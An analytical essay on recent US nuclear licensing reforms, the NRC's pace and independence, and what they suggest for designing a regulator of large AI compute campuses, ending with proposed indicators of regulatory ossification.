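The NRC did contribute to the delay at Vogtle. In 2009 it began requiring designers of new reactors to consider the effects of a large airliner crash, so Westinghouse had to redesign the building around the reactor. In 2012 inspectors found that steel bars in Unit 3's foundation did not match the approved design, and Southern Nuclear could not pour the concrete until it received an amendment in March 2013. The National Academies attribute part of the overrun to major design changes needed during construction, after the certified design was fixed.

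These costs can be compared only roughly. Even if licensing had cost Vogtle's owners $500 million, as much as NuScale's first application, that would equal 2.4 percent of the $21 billion overrun. This estimate leaves out the higher price of parts and labor that meet nuclear quality rules, which nobody has managed to separate from other costs. On the available evidence, poor preparation did more harm than slow reviews.

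That is only partly reassuring for compute. Vogtle's review took about a quarter of the 16 years between the application and the opening of Unit 4. The example campus takes only 12 months to build, so a four-year review before construction would take up 80 percent of the total time. Delay would also matter far more than the cost of applying. A $500 million application would be about 1.4 percent of the campus's $37 billion cost, and roughly what the owner loses for each month the finished campus stands idle.

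### Ordering a regulator to go faster

Congress began the current reforms with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed with large majorities from both parties. The act directed the NRC to regulate efficiently and not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy. It also cut the hourly fee for advanced reactor applicants from about $320 to about $150 and set deadlines for certain applications.

President Trump's order of May 2025 went much further. He argued that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from the most remote risks without enough regard for the downsides of this caution. As evidence, he said that companies had completed 133 of the reactors authorized between 1954 and 1978, but that only two of those authorized since then had entered commercial operation. The order set deadlines of 18 months for new reactors and a year for existing ones. These run from "the first required step"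 and may pause only if the applicant is at fault. The order also told the NRC to cut its staff, with possible exceptions for work such as licensing new reactors, and to assign at least 20 officials to writing new rules.

The order gave the NRC nine months to propose a complete revision of its regulations and 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to finish it. The agency missed both deadlines for much of the work. In September 2026, its chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters that the overhaul would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). The table shows where the main parts of the overhaul stood in early December.

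| Reform | Main change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | Licensing rules for any reactor technology | In force since April 29, 2026 |
| Mandatory hearings | Fewer required findings, so hearings can be earlier | In force since May 15, 2026 |
| Expiry dates | Some existing rules lapse unless renewed | In force since January 8, 2026 |
| Government test data | Applicants can use results from military and Energy Department reactors | Final October 22; due to take effect in late November |
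| Contested hearings | Three tracks with completion dates | Final October 30; due to take effect in early December |
| Advisory committee | Fewer automatic reviews | Issued in November; due to take effect February 1, 2027 |
| Part 57 | Quick licensing for microreactors | Proposed |
| July package | Changes from design approval to decommissioning | Proposed |
| September package | Backfits, reporting and staffing | Proposed |

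Rules meant to speed up licensing can take years to write. Congress asked for Part 53 in 2019, and Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that the work took more than five years. Some companies called earlier drafts unusable. An NRC official now expects reviews under Part 53 to take 18 months or less and the cost of applying to fall by half or more. In 2023 the NRC estimated that one applicant using an earlier draft would save the company and the agency a combined $53.6 million to $68.2 million. But according to Gayed, the NRC had received no applications under Part 53 by November 2026, so these estimates are untested.

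The later rules came much faster, and outsiders had less time to study them. The public had about four months to comment on Part 53. The July package runs to 553 pages, according to Power Magazine, and the NRC allowed 45 days for comments, so a reader would have had to read about 12 pages a day. In the *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, Judi Greenwald, president of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, counted eight proposals with comment periods in July and August alone. A small public-interest group could not have examined all of them properly.

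It is too early to say how much the order has sped up licensing. The NRC has recently decided on TerraPower's construction permit and several license renewals ahead of schedule. But the 16-month review of Hermes 2 ended six months before the order, and TerraPower applied in 2024, so the agency was already getting faster. The number of unfinished amendment requests was also higher in June 2026 than nine months earlier. Managers may have prioritized high-profile reviews while other work piled up.

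### A smaller role for the advisory committee

The November rule ends the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' automatic review of license renewals because the Atomic Energy Act does not require one. The NRC can still ask for the committee's advice on an unusual case.

The time saved on each renewal is small. Gayed reports that the NRC estimates savings of 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel on each of 85 expected renewals. At $320 an hour for review, that comes to about $51,000 per renewal and $4.3 million in total. Ending the committee's three-yearly review of the NRC's safety research saves more, $16.1 million. Gayed, who writes for investors, argues that the committee had become a second regulator repeating the staff's work. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change and told the NRC's press office that it reflects the committee's mission, according to Newsroom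 America.

Dropping the renewal reviews seems reasonable, because the NRC has done so many of them. It is more worrying that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards can no longer start general studies without the commissioners' approval. Outside experts are most useful when they can raise subjects the agency would prefer to leave alone. In July the committee found gaps in the NRC's proposals, including thin guidance on changes that companies would approve themselves.

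A compute regulator's outside experts could likewise skip routine applications, but they should be free to choose which subjects and past decisions to examine.

### Is the NRC still independent?

Congress created the NRC to separate safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, and critics think the reforms are undoing that separation. In a September 2026 report, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded that President Trump's orders had "compromised the political independence" of the agency, partly because the NRC must now send changes to its regulations to the White House for approval. Trump also dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without giving a specific reason.

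Former NRC chairs, including Allison Macfarlane and Stephen Burns, warned in 2025 that political pressure could lead to unsafe decisions and make the public lose trust in the industry. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the orders would weaken the NRC's oversight and that the industry would fail if safety was not a priority. Staff losses are another concern because new employees need years to learn how to review a reactor. According to news reports in 2025, nearly 200 of about 2,900 staff had left since the start of the year.

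Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety engineers writing for the AI Now Institute, link looser nuclear rules to the AI industry. AI companies want between 5 and 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028, but building a nuclear plant often takes 10 to 20 years. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that this mismatch pressures regulators to lower their standards, and that a supposed AI arms race is used to justify lowering them. They also see a conflict of interest when AI companies invest in the reactor developers that will supply their data centers.

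Their main example is radiation. The NRC has long assumed that harm is proportional to dose and that no dose is completely safe, and it has required companies to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. In his order, President Trump called both ideas flawed and told the NRC to reconsider them. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that nobody has a well-tested alternative. A National Academies committee that reviewed the evidence in 2006 supported the assumption, though the effects of very small doses are too slight to measure directly.

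They also criticize plans to have language models draft licensing documents. A company writes a safety analysis partly to understand its own plant, and it may learn much less if software writes the text. A compute regulator would almost certainly face this problem, since its applicants would be the companies that make the language models. These companies could produce thousands of polished pages in a day, and the regulator would need to question their staff in person to find out whether they understood what they had submitted.

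Nieh denies that the NRC has lost its independence. He told Reuters that the agency follows the administration's general policies but makes its own regulatory decisions, and said of the 18-month target that "we will not issue a decision if it's not safe". He also defends the new rules, arguing that many of the old ones date from a time when engineers knew less about reactors and had weaker tools for analyzing them. Reactor developers broadly agree with him.

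One of the final rules partly supports Nieh's assurance. The executive order told the NRC to look only at new risks when the military or the Energy Department had already tested a reactor design. Under the rule the agency adopted in October, applicants must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The NRC can therefore still make its own judgment. But a chairman the president can dismiss may find it hard to refuse a project the White House wants, and no public dispute of that kind has yet tested Nieh's assurance.

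A compute regulator would be under at least as much pressure, because governments see AI as a source of military and economic power and delays are expensive. Congress could reduce the risk by giving the regulator's leaders fixed terms, if the courts allow it, and by requiring them to publish any instruction they receive about a particular application.

### The warning against an "NRC for AI"

Several opponents of AI regulation cite nuclear power as a warning. In his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen blamed the precautionary principle for preventing the widespread use of nuclear power and called this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime. He also argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued that a licensing agency could do to AI what regulation did to nuclear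 energy.

People can see the victims of a reactor accident, but not those who die from air pollution because a nuclear plant was never built. An agency that answers only for accidents will therefore tend to be too cautious. Similarly, an AI regulator could prevent a theft of model weights and never learn that it had also delayed a useful drug.

However, American utilities were already canceling reactors in the 1970s, before Three Mile Island, because electricity demand was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. For almost thirty years after that, no company applied to build a new power reactor. President Trump's comparison of the periods before and after 1978 therefore reflects a lack of applications as well as a lack of approvals. Supporters of the warning can reply that fear of the NRC kept companies from applying, but the record doesn't show how much it did.

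Slow reviews are a more urgent concern for AI than for nuclear power because demand for computing is growing rapidly and builders can finish a campus in a year. Slow licensing could easily become the main obstacle to building, and developers could move their work to a country without licenses. But a compute license need not cover ordinary software or small data centers, where most of the industry's newcomers work.

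### Signs that a compute regulator is ossifying

A regulator rarely notices that it is becoming rigid, because each extra question or requirement seems sensible at the time. Congress could require it to publish a quarterly report of the measurements below. The warning levels are suggestions for a regulator overseeing sites like the example campus.

| Sign | Measurement | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
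| The queue is growing | Open requests divided by the number completed each month | More than 2 months of work |
| Reviews take too long for the technology | Median time from application to decision | More than 1 month for a routine change |
| The rules no longer fit | How many companies have needed the same exemption | 3 companies |
| Requirements only accumulate | Hours needed to prepare a standard application | A rise of more than 10% in a year |
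| Staff ask unnecessary questions | Share of questions that lead to a change in the design, the license or the decision | Below 20% |
| Tests are out of date | Median age of the required model tests | More than 12 months |
| Newcomers have stopped applying | Licenses issued to companies that never held one before | None for 2 years |
| Work is moving elsewhere | Share of American developers' large training runs that take place abroad | A rise in 4 quarters in a row |
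| Approval has become automatic | Share of approvals in which outside experts later find a serious mistake | More than 5% |

By the measure in the first row, the NRC had about ten and a half months of amendment requests waiting in June 2026, although it was finishing almost all its reviews within their time limits. A compute regulator could gradually build up a similar backlog. Suppose it oversees 20 campuses that each need eight amendments a year, or 160 in total. If it completes 150 a year, all on time, it will report an on-time rate of 100 percent, but after four years it will have 40 requests waiting, which is more than three months of work.

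A gradual buildup of requirements is even harder to notice. If the regulator adds 20 small requirements a year and each takes an applicant five hours to address, after five years each application will take 500 more hours. For 160 applications a year, that is 80,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 40 people. The regulator should therefore measure how long a few companies take to prepare the same standard application each year. Counting the rules would be much less informative, because one badly written rule can take longer to address than ten good ones.

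The last row in the table is a check against hasty approvals. Officials who have to improve all the other numbers could do it by approving everything quickly, so outside experts should re-examine a fairly large random sample of decisions. If one approval in 20 contains a serious mistake, a sample of 20 approvals has a 36 percent chance of including none of the flawed ones, and a sample of 60 has about a 5 percent chance.
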